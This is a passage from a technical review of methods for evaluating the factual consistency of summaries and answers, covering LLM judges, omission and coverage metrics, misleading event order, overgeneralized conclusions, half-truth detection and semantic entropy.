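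These results show that the information is present, but they don't show that the judge uses it. The training and test summaries also shared articles and summarization systems, which could have helped the probes. Still, someone with an open-weight judge and enough expert ratings could use a probe to check whether a poor score is due to a poor prompt.

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how two small judge models, Themis and Prometheus, produce a rating. They made pairs of summaries that differed in one type of error. While the model processed the faulty summary, they replaced part of its internal state with the matching part from the clean one and measured how far the rating recovered. Early layers registered the altered word, middle layers carried the information to the end of the input, and the rating formed around layer 25 or 26 of 32.

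The judges responded to the specific error, but they didn't treat every factual error as serious. Themis typically gave 2 out of 5 to summaries with a swapped name, an antonym or a negation. Summaries with a changed number or date got 3, the same as those with a spelling mistake. The study excluded pairs whose rating barely changed, so it doesn't show how often the judges missed an error completely. Both judges are small models built to grade text quality in general. An evaluator who cares about numbers should ask the judge about them explicitly.

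### How accurate current judges are

Scores have risen slowly on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of claims and source documents behind the earlier comparison of checkers. *HalluGuard* reports average balanced accuracy across its 11 datasets of 75.9% for GPT-4o from May 2024 and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed frontier model by itself on a sample of 2,992 claims, and it scored 79.6%. It accepted 79.7% of the supported claims and rejected 79.5% of the unsupported ones.

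The frontier model handled the news summaries with a single wrong detail fairly well, scoring 75.0% on the sampled summaries. The cheaper commercial model, which had missed most of the faulty ones, scored 67.1% on the full set. But on ExpertQA the frontier model scored only 60.3%, about the same as the other leading systems.

Language models have become much better at most other tasks since 2024, so errors in the human labels may explain part of the slow progress. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested this on SummEval and on QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a reason and then quote the shortest unsupported passage, or answer "none". Their prompt is close to the second one at the start of this section, but it covers additions as well as contradictions.

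The models matched the original labels on 86 to 89% of the summaries. On SummEval, this is only a modest improvement over a judge that called every summary consistent, which would score about 82%. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. With the revised labels, the models' accuracy rose to between 90 and 96%.

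The true improvement is probably smaller. The reviewers, two of the researchers, could see the models' reasons, and persuasive ones may have swayed them. When the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the models' verdicts counted as votes. They didn't recheck summaries on which both models agreed with the label, so shared mistakes remained. Even so, a judge that quotes the passage it objects to gives reviewers something specific to check, and some apparent errors by judges are clearly errors in the benchmark.

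Judges with similar accuracy can also make very different errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with several decision models, which choose from a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. On RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries based on source documents, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones, while Perplexity's model missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

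If 50 of 1,000 summaries were faulty, GPT-6 Sol would catch about 47 of them and also flag 274 good ones. Perplexity's model would catch about 34 and flag 30 good ones. GPT-6 Sol is better for a safety check in which a person reviews every flag, and Perplexity's model is better when false alarms are a serious problem. Judging all 2,675 texts cost about 9 cents with Perplexity's model and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so a prompt that requires quotations might give different results.

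RAGTruth combines contradictions with unsupported additions. The study's nearest test of contradictions alone uses texts that contradict themselves, either documents with an inserted contradiction or chains of reasoning with incompatible steps. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy on this test was 77.1%, and the best decision model scored 73.3%. Jev, a decision model that scored within 0.2 points of GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth, scored only 69.0%. It missed 49% of the documents with an inserted contradiction and 81% of the contradictory chains of reasoning. Finding a contradiction within one text differs somewhat from comparing two texts, but an evaluator could not have foreseen this weakness from Jev's RAGTruth score.

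## Detecting omission and changed emphasis

Checking each statement in a summary against the source can reveal contradictions but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no statement in the summary to check. To find omissions, an evaluator has to take each fact in the source and look for it in the summary.

### Measuring coverage

Ragas' recall score works in this direction. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for answers that draw on several background texts. Its score is the share of relevant background facts that the answer covers.

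They tested three ways of sorting the facts into covered and missing:

- NLI: a language model splits the answer and the background texts into claims and labels pairs of them. A background claim is covered if a claim in the answer entails it.
- Questions: a language model writes questions about the facts, answers each one from the answer and from the background texts, and compares the results.
- End to end: a language model reads everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts.

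The NLI version takes a lot of compute because it also compares the background claims with one another to remove duplicates. With *a* claims in the answer and *b* in the background texts, it needs 2*ab* + *b*(*b* − 1) comparisons, which is 3,450 for 10 answer claims and 50 background claims.

The NLI version was also the least accurate. In a manual check of 50 cases, its lists were completely right in 48%, compared with 66% for the question version and 88% for the end-to-end version. Dejl and colleagues think the NLI version does worse because it judges claims without their context, a familiar problem with splitting texts.

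With long background texts, the end-to-end version sometimes failed to match a fact with its paraphrase, and so reported the fact as omitted. Its accuracy also varied about five times as much between language models as the question version's did.

Scores from different versions aren't comparable. When Dejl and colleagues used two versions to score the same model's answers to 500 Reddit questions, the average was 0.71 with the question version and 0.83 with the end-to-end version. They suspect that the question version divides the background texts into more facts, so there are more for an answer to omit.

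### Deciding which facts matter

A coverage score depends on which facts the evaluator expects to find. If the evaluator expects every fact in the source, every short summary does badly, which is partly why FOF-80M gave low scores to accurate news summaries.

One earlier measure avoids listing the facts by setting a target number K:

score = min(number of verified facts / K, 1)

With K = 2, the trial report gets full marks whether it leaves out the side effects or the fall in deaths. The score can't show which fact is missing, and that may matter a great deal to a reader.

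Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list exactly which facts an answer should contain, so they have a language model rate how relevant each background fact is to the user's question, and they discard facts rated below a cut-off. The score therefore depends on the question. If the user asked whether the drug saves lives, the shortened trial report might score 1, because the side effects would fall below the cut-off. If the user asked whether the drug is safe, the side effects might be the only relevant fact, and the same text would score 0.

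This works for answers to questions, but many summaries have no question attached, so the evaluator has to decide what the summary is for. Someone checking many summaries of the same kind can write a short list of required facts by hand. For drug trials, it might include the number of patients, the main result and any serious side effects. The choice of facts is debatable, but a written list at least lets other people see it and object.

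Coverage scoring also depends on the background texts being correct. If one of them contains a false claim, an answer gets a lower score for leaving that claim out.

News articles often have no single source to use as a reference. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a misinformation detector that compares an article with other coverage and writes out whatever fact seems to be missing. Earlier detectors mostly recorded only that something was missing, or what type of omission it was. A written-out fact is more useful to an evaluator, who can look it up and decide whether it belonged in the article.

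### Changing a fact in the source

Coverage measures check whether the source's facts appear in the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes a fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely.

Suppose the evaluator changes the 12% in the trial report to 30%. A language model given the altered report should assign a lower probability to the summary "The drug cut deaths by 12%". Its probability for "The drug cut deaths" should barely change, because that summary omits the figure.

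The model does not write a summary of its own. It reads the source X and then the finished summary S, and a program records the probability that the model gives each of the summary's T tokens. The average log-probability is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

If X′ is the altered source, the fall in this average is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large Δ means that the summary depends on the fact. The omission score is −Δ, so that a higher score means an omission is more likely. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

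| Summary | ℓ with the original source | ℓ with the altered source | Δ | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug cut deaths by 12%. | −1.00 | −1.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| The drug cut deaths. | −1.10 | −1.12 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The result can depend on the replacement, so Karkehabadi and colleagues also average Δ over up to three different ones.

They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were the same except that one left out a chosen fact. The facts were mostly qualifications, quantities and reasons for decisions. In one pair, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". Many of the omissions were therefore a loss of detail, which is harder to notice than a missing sentence.

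The table gives the AUROC for ranking summaries with the omission above summaries without it.

| Language model | One replacement | Average of replacements | Mismatched replacements | One replacement, adjusted for paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.553 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.543 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.533 | 0.624 |

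The best method that used only the texts, an NLI model that tested whether the summary entailed the fact, scored 0.640. The replacement method fell close to chance when the researchers used mismatched replacements from other examples or deleted an unrelated part of the source. Its score therefore depends on the chosen fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it (0.731 to 0.787), so an evaluator may not need to think up alternatives.

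The adjusted results in the last column are weaker. If a summary copies the phrase "nearly three quarters", any change to that phrase in the source can make the summary less likely, even if the meaning stays the same. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore reworded the fact without altering it, measured the effect and subtracted it from Δ. AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, slightly below the NLI model's 0.640. Some of the fall may be noise, because subtracting one uncertain measurement from another adds uncertainty and the adjusted figures cover only 76 of the pairs. But much of the original signal evidently came from shared wording, which also undermines cosine similarity.

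The benchmark has only 80 pairs, and an automatic check found construction errors in 12 of them, though leaving these out barely changed the results. A bigger weakness is that the competing methods, several of which the researchers adapted from published systems, did not include a strong LLM judge. The obvious alternative is to show a current model the summary and ask whether it contains the fact. A good model could probably easily tell "nearly three quarters" from "a large share".

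Because Δ is an average over tokens, it shrinks as the summary gets longer. If the altered source lowers the log-probability of only one token by 4, Δ is 0.4 for a summary of 10 tokens and 0.02 for one of 200. The method also probably can't distinguish an omission from a contradiction. A summary with 21% in place of the source's 12% could get the same high omission score as a summary with no figure, because neither depends on the 12%.

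### True events in a misleading order

When two texts contain the same facts with a different emphasis, coverage is complete and each text entails the other. The order of the facts is the easiest kind of emphasis to measure. Changing the order doesn't affect whether the trial report is true, but readers of a story usually assume that events happened in the order they are told, and often that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

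Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Mike, who is violent towards Amy. She leaves him and later goes out with John. A version that puts the outing first suggests it provoked the violence, although each event in it happened.

The MontageLie benchmark tests whether evaluators notice when a summary changes the order of events. It uses 1,303 TV transcripts and literary texts, each with a summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary by adding one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones already in the text.

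The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / [n(n − 1)/2]

Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts one pair out of order and gives 0.1, while reversing the whole list gives 1. Zheng and colleagues made four versions of each summary, from "easy" (0.80 to 0.90) to "extreme" (0.05 to 0.15), where only a few pairs are out of order. Annotators checked 200 of the altered summaries and found that, at every level, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact.

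An evaluator should score the original summary above the altered one. These are the AUROCs:

| Evaluator | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.565 | 0.557 | 0.559 |
| AlignScore | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| Qwen-3-32B as judge | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.688 | 0.586 | 0.642 |
| DoveScore | 0.691 | 0.579 | 0.653 |

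FActScore performed at chance, as expected, because it checks claims separately and ignores their order. The judges did better because they read the whole summary, but even the best judge performed poorly.

Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini retell each summary with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, while keeping the true sequence of events clear. The evaluators' scores hardly changed, which the researchers consider a strength. This result would be more impressive if the scores had changed for the misleading versions, because a method that ignores order also passes this test.

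DoveScore is their attempt at a better method. A language model splits the summary into events and descriptions, and checks each against the source. It then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary. The score is

DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

Here S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, S_EO is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two orders, and α is the share of facts that are events. Suppose a summary has four events and one description, all correct, but two neighbouring events are swapped. One of the six pairs of events is in the wrong order, so S_EO is 0.83 and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.87. FActScore would give the same summary a score of 1.

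DoveScore used GPT-4o-mini for every step and beat the same model used as a simple judge by only 0.01. It did slightly worse at the extreme level. Its formula gives every pair of events the same weight, so swapping two unrelated scenes lowers the score as much as reversing a cause and its effect.

### Emphasis change or implied contradiction

On a strict reading, the order of two sentences doesn't establish the order of the events they describe. "Amy went out with John. Mike was violent towards her" is true whichever event happened first. On this reading, a MontageLie summary changes only the emphasis.

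But under the common-sense definition, two texts contradict each other if they are very unlikely to be true together. The writing instructions for MontageLie placed each event after the previous ones, and annotators nearly always found a change in meaning. If the summary conveys that the outing came before the violence, and the source has the violence first, the two conflict about the order of events. Most of these summaries are therefore better described as implied contradictions.

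The implied cause is less certain. Some readers will conclude that the outing provoked Mike, while others will notice only the order of events. Annotators already disagree about implicature in ordinary NLI pairs, and they would probably disagree here too.

An evaluator can deal with the clearer part by turning the sequence of events into claims. A pipeline can extract a claim such as "Mike was violent before Amy went out with John", and an NLI model or LLM judge can check it. In a long story, the evaluator would need to choose the pairs of events that matter, because 20 events make 190 pairs.

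The judges in MontageLie date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better, but there is evidence that newer models have a related weakness. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report that 12 of 14 models accepted unsupported conclusions drawn from truthful posts more than 65% of the time. They also report that a check for direct support raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

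True statements that don't apply to the question can also mislead a model. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models such statements alongside questions they had answered correctly on their own. The models switched to the tempting wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% when the added statement was false. OLMo-2-13B was unusually easy to mislead, and the other five models averaged 21%.

Penalizing every change of order would be a mistake. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models kept closer to the order of the source, but annotators rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful, so a metric that rewarded source order would have favoured the summaries they rated less faithful.

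### Prominence

A writer can also change the emphasis by giving a fact more or less space, or by moving it to the headline or the last paragraph. If a summary of the drug trial describes the fall in deaths in five sentences and the side effects in half a sentence, its recall and precision are both perfect.

Prominence is easy to measure once a pipeline has matched the claims in two texts. The evaluator can record where each claim first appears and what share of the words it gets. In the reordered trial report, the side effects move from last place to first. Deciding how large a shift has to be before it misleads anyone is much harder, since every summary gives some facts a larger share of the words than the source did.

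News previews are an extreme case because many people see only the headline and picture. The article may contain every relevant fact while the preview leaves out one that would change the reader's impression. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models that process both images and text can detect such previews. Standard models were biased towards calling previews acceptable and often missed the subtler cases. Models that reason before answering found more of the misleading previews but also flagged harmless differences as deceptive. An evaluator who uses a reasoning model should therefore include plenty of ordinary previews in the test set to measure false alarms.

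### Dropped hedges and widened conclusions

A summary can also state a finding more strongly than its source. This usually changes what has to be true, not just the tone. "The drug may cut deaths" does not entail "The drug cuts deaths". Similarly, a trial in which a drug cut deaths among 1,200 patients does not guarantee that it does so for patients in general. In both cases, the stronger statement adds a claim. An accurate entailment test should therefore detect a dropped hedge, though NLI models sometimes treat an event that somebody anticipated as one that happened.

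Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often summaries widen a conclusion. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. A text had a "generalized" conclusion if it contained at least one of these:

- A generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no "many" or "75%" to limit it.
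- A result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- A recommendation to act, such as that doctors should use a treatment.

One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain type. ChatGPT's summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

The table shows the share of texts with a generalized conclusion among the 100 medical abstracts and among summaries of them by the newer models in the study. For the right-hand column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

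| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the whole study, asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, though the Claude model in the table improved. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced those odds by 76%.

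Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of the full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. These experts write for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller for press releases or newspaper reports.

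All ten models are now old, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones. The definition of overgeneralization is also debatable. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but urges caution about its conclusions because it uses "overgeneralization" in such a specific sense. For example, a change to the present tense can count, though many people would read "coffee does not significantly increase" the problem as an ordinary way of reporting what a study found. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizations can be justified and useful, and they did not assess whether the evidence supported the ones they found. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original.

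LLM judges may have trouble noticing when a summary widens a conclusion. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up that compared laypeople, scientists and language models, suggests that models overrate the credibility of generic claims. If so, a judge could easily accept "The drug cuts deaths" as a fair summary of one trial. A more specific prompt might help, such as one that asks the judge to list which people each conclusion covers and how certain it is, first in the source and then in the summary.

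Counting hedging words is a simpler but crude check. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Their frequency fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while that of assertive words such as "show" and "prove" stayed level. This is consistent with language models removing signs of caution, but the two sets of abstracts describe different research, and researchers' habits may have changed for other reasons. Comparing each summary with its own source would give better evidence, but a count still couldn't show whether the writer removed a hedge from the main finding or from a minor remark.

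### Half-truths

A half-truth is an accurate statement that suggests a conclusion the omitted facts would undermine. Political fact-checkers have long graded such claims, and their archives are now the main source of data for detecting them.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact counts omissions against a statement's truthfulness. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reproduces the site's grade definitions. A "True" statement is accurate and has nothing significant missing. A "Mostly True" statement is accurate but needs clarification or more information. A "Half True" statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A "Mostly False" statement contains some truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression.

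Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Beware of deception*, call half-truths "lies of omission". They trained a BERT classifier to label PolitiFact claims as true, half-true or false, and it reached an F1 of 0.82. They used an NLI model to select the evidence, reasoning that a hidden fact neither supports nor contradicts the claim and so gets the neutral label. But the evidence came from the fact-checkers' justifications, so the fact-checkers had already done most of what detecting an omission requires by finding the missing fact and explaining why it mattered.

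Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, removed the paragraphs that explain the verdict and kept the rest of each article as evidence. Their example is a claim that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century, which shows that the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work. Their system, TRACER, takes these steps:

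1. Separate the evidence that the claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out.
2. Infer the conclusion that the claim is meant to suggest.
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion, and test whether it would still hold if each one were false.
4. Find omitted evidence that bears on the important assumptions, and use it to reconsider the original verdict.

Adding TRACER to two existing fact-checking methods raised their F1 on half-truths from 44.4% to 60.5% and from 52.8% to 60.2%. With TRACER, the methods found 67% and 79% of the half-truths, but about half of the claims they labelled half-true actually belonged to another category. Overall accuracy rose to 81.9% and 78.5%, but labelling every claim false would have scored 75%, since that share of the test claims was false.

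The two studies define half-truths differently. Tang and colleagues count "Mostly True" claims as half-truths and "Mostly False" claims as false. Singamsetty and colleagues count "Mostly True" claims as true and "Mostly False" claims, which their dataset labels "barely true", as half-truths. The studies' F1 scores are therefore not comparable. More importantly, researchers who share a source of labels still disagree about which claims mislead by omission.

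### Should a misleading selection count as an error?

People who want to count misleading selections as errors point to their effect on readers. A summary that omits a drug's side effects can mislead a patient into taking the drug, even if every sentence is true. In the Live Science article *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters similarly warned that generalization can seem harmless or even helpful until one realizes it has changed the meaning of the research.

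Critics object that "misleading" is a matter of opinion. The Cato Institute's *misleading panic over misinformation* criticizes how often people use "misinformation" for claims that someone considers misleading but that are not objectively false. Every summary leaves facts out, so a critic who dislikes its conclusion can nearly always find an omission to call misleading. The half-truth studies draw conflicting boundaries, which gives this objection some support.

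Much of the disagreement is about whether people can reliably identify the implied conclusion. Sometimes the conclusion is stated in the claim. The unemployment claim includes the statement that the figure shows the policies are working, so a fact-checker can dispute it directly. In other cases, the conclusion exists only in the reader's interpretation. Tang and colleagues had a language model infer such conclusions, and human annotators agreed with the model's quality ratings on at least 92% of a sample of 100. This shows that the inferred conclusions were plausible, but other readers might have drawn different ones.

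An evaluator who wants to measure factual disagreement should count misleading selections of facts separately from wrong figures. With a single error rate, nobody can tell whether a model invents numbers or writes one-sided summaries, and these problems need different remedies. Separating them also lets people who disagree about what is misleading use the same contradiction count.

The evaluator can make the separate count less subjective by writing a sentence that states what the text implies and checking it against the source. For a summary that leaves out the side effects, the sentence might be "The drug had no serious side effects", which the trial report contradicts. If several people independently write the same implied sentence, the summary is probably misleading. If they write different sentences, or can't think of one, the missing fact is better recorded as an ordinary omission.

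## Measuring whether a model's answers agree with each other

In most of the comparisons so far, one text was the source or reference for the other. When an evaluator asks a model the same question several times to see whether its answers conflict, no answer has that role, so the evaluator has to compare them all with one another. The evaluator can reword the question each time to see whether the wording affects the answer, or repeat it word for word to see how much the answer varies because of randomness in how the model generates text alone.

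### Averaging over pairs of answers

The usual score is the average agreement over all pairs of answers. For n answers y₁ to yₙ, it is

consistency = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} f(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The agreement function f gives each pair of answers a number from 0 to 1. Early studies used exact match, which is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. This works for one-word answers but treats every paraphrase as a disagreement.

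Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, seem to have been the first to compare several functions that can handle longer answers. They tried BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their vectors, a classifier trained to detect paraphrases, and the entailment and contradiction outputs of an NLI model. The answers came from GPT-3 and several much smaller OPT models, which responded to 3,962 rewordings of 817 questions. GPT-3 answered only a sample of 100 questions. These are some of the average scores, multiplied by 100:

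| Model | BERTScore | Paraphrase | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, always choosing the likeliest word | 92.3 | 62.2 | 42.5 | 11.3 |
| OPT-2.7B, always choosing the likeliest word | 90.3 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| OPT-2.7B, choosing words at random by probability | 85.8 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 36.7 |

The same GPT-3 answers are 92% consistent by one function and 43% by another, so a consistency score can't be interpreted unless the evaluator also reports the function. BERTScore is the least useful of the four because it stayed between 85 and 93 for every model and setting, while entailment ranged from 4 to 43.

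Three volunteers also labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with newer models and added an entropy-based score, explained below. The table gives each function's rank correlation with the human labels.

| Agreement function | 2022 study | 2023 study |
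|---|---|---|
| Entropy over groups of answers | – | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | – |
| Paraphrase classifier | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Word overlap | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Contradiction | −0.28 | – |

The volunteers had to call a pair inconsistent whenever the two answers were not equivalent, so compatible answers that mentioned different things counted as inconsistent. A contradiction score is supposed to ignore such pairs, so this rule helps make it look like a poor choice here. The table shows that entailment is a good test of equivalence, but not which function best detects conflicts. The entropy score also had an advantage because it used a language model that saw the question along with each pair of answers.

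Answers varied more when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. In the 2023 study, the paraphrase classifier gave a later version of GPT-3 a score of 82 when only the randomness setting changed, but 54 when the question was reworded. Someone who only repeats a question could easily overestimate how stable the answers are.

### Checking one answer against the others

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is a method for finding unreliable sentences in a single answer. The evaluator samples several more answers to the same question and checks each sentence of the original against them. The method assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while details it makes up will vary from one sample to the next.

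In one version, an NLI model takes each extra answer as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. The score leaves out the neutral probability:

score = P(contradiction) / [P(entailment) + P(contradiction)]

The average over all the samples is the sentence's final score, and a high value suggests an invention.

Leaving out the neutral probability makes the score misleading when the other answers don't mention a claim. The invented NLI probabilities from the earlier example show this if the trial report is treated as a sampled answer. "The drug lowered mortality by 12%" has an entailment probability of 0.96 and a contradiction probability of 0.01, so it scores 0.01. "The drug cut deaths by 21%" scores 0.98. But "The trial ran for two years" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, so it scores 0.6, even though its neutral probability is 0.95. If those two small probabilities were swapped,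 it would score 0.4.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group a model's answers by meaning and then measure how spread out the answers are across the groups. They designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily each time the model responds.

The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new one joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own. When p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

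entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers are in one group, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when each of the n answers is in its own group. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but counting the answers in each group worked about as well.

Suppose a model gives these five answers to a question about the drug trial:

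- The drug cut deaths by 12%.
- Mortality fell 12% with the drug.
- Deaths were 12% lower with the drug.
- The drug cut deaths by 21%.
- Mortality fell 21% with the drug.

There are two groups, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67.

Now suppose the third answer also says that 30 patients had serious side effects. It still entails the other two 12% answers, but they no longer entail it, so it forms its own group. The shares become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the entropy rises to 1.05, even though the conflict between 12% and 21% hasn't changed. The table adds a more extreme case.

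| Answers | Pairs that entail each other | Pairs that contradict | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three say 12%, two say 21% | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 |
| The same, but one 12% answer adds a detail | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.05 |
| All five say 12%, each with a different added detail | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.61 |

In the last row, five answers that agree about the drug have the highest possible entropy, more than twice the entropy of the answers that conflict. Only the count of contradictory pairs ranks the three cases sensibly.

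Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which a model was asked when a television service was launched. Some answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Semantic entropy still predicts errors fairly well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. The questions mostly called for a single short fact, which limits room for added details. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into claims and turned each claim into a question, because a model asked to write the same passage again may cover other parts of the person's life.

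### How often the grouping goes wrong

Putting equivalent answers in different groups makes a model look less consistent than it is, while putting conflicting answers in the same group makes it look more consistent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists both as sources of error.

An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that an NLI model grouped short answers with 94% accuracy. Most of the errors separated wordy refusals that all meant "I don't know". *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports the opposite error. In a sample of 200 pairs that a smaller NLI model had grouped together, 8% clearly did not belong together. On two sets of trivia-style questions, grouping with this model also predicted wrong answers less well than exact match did, by 1.1 to 2.6 points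 of AUROC. An NLI model may not be worth using when answers are only a word or two long.

Answers of different lengths are harder to compare. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested NLI models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average similarity was only 0.29. An ordinary sentence encoder had the opposite problem, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between correct answers and copies with only the key fact changed.

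Hoche and colleagues then trained their own encoder, which reads the question together with each answer. For training data, they had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same questions repeatedly and another model mark each answer right or wrong. The encoder learned to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong answers farther from them. The geometric limits on cosine similarity don't prevent this, because agreeing answers should be close together and all other answers can be far apart.

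Replacing the NLI model with this encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. Across seven methods and 18 combinations of models and datasets, the encoder improved 120 of 126 results. It is also about 30 times faster, since it processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair. The study's main gap is that it didn't test a large language model to group the answers. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for that job, and a current model would probably do it much better.

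In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) use a simpler remedy. They extract a short answer from each response and group only those, so extra details elsewhere in a response can't split a group. This can hide a real difference if the short answer drops a qualifier such as "among patients over 65". *Calibrated?* (2026) uses another simple remedy, prompting a language model to group medical answers by diagnosis or treatment and ignore how much explanation they include. It notes that several groupings of the same answers can be valid. The evaluator has to decide which differences matter, and a prompt at least records that decision.

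Code needs a different test. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that NLI models put all the sampled programs into one group on more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks, which made the entropy zero on those tasks. Grouping programs by whether they behave the same way worked much better.

Even perfect grouping can underestimate entropy when there are few samples, because rare answers may not appear at all. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this with the usual ten samples. They adapt a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. With n answers in k groups, f₁ of which contain a single answer, the estimated total number of groups is

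kn / (n − f₁)

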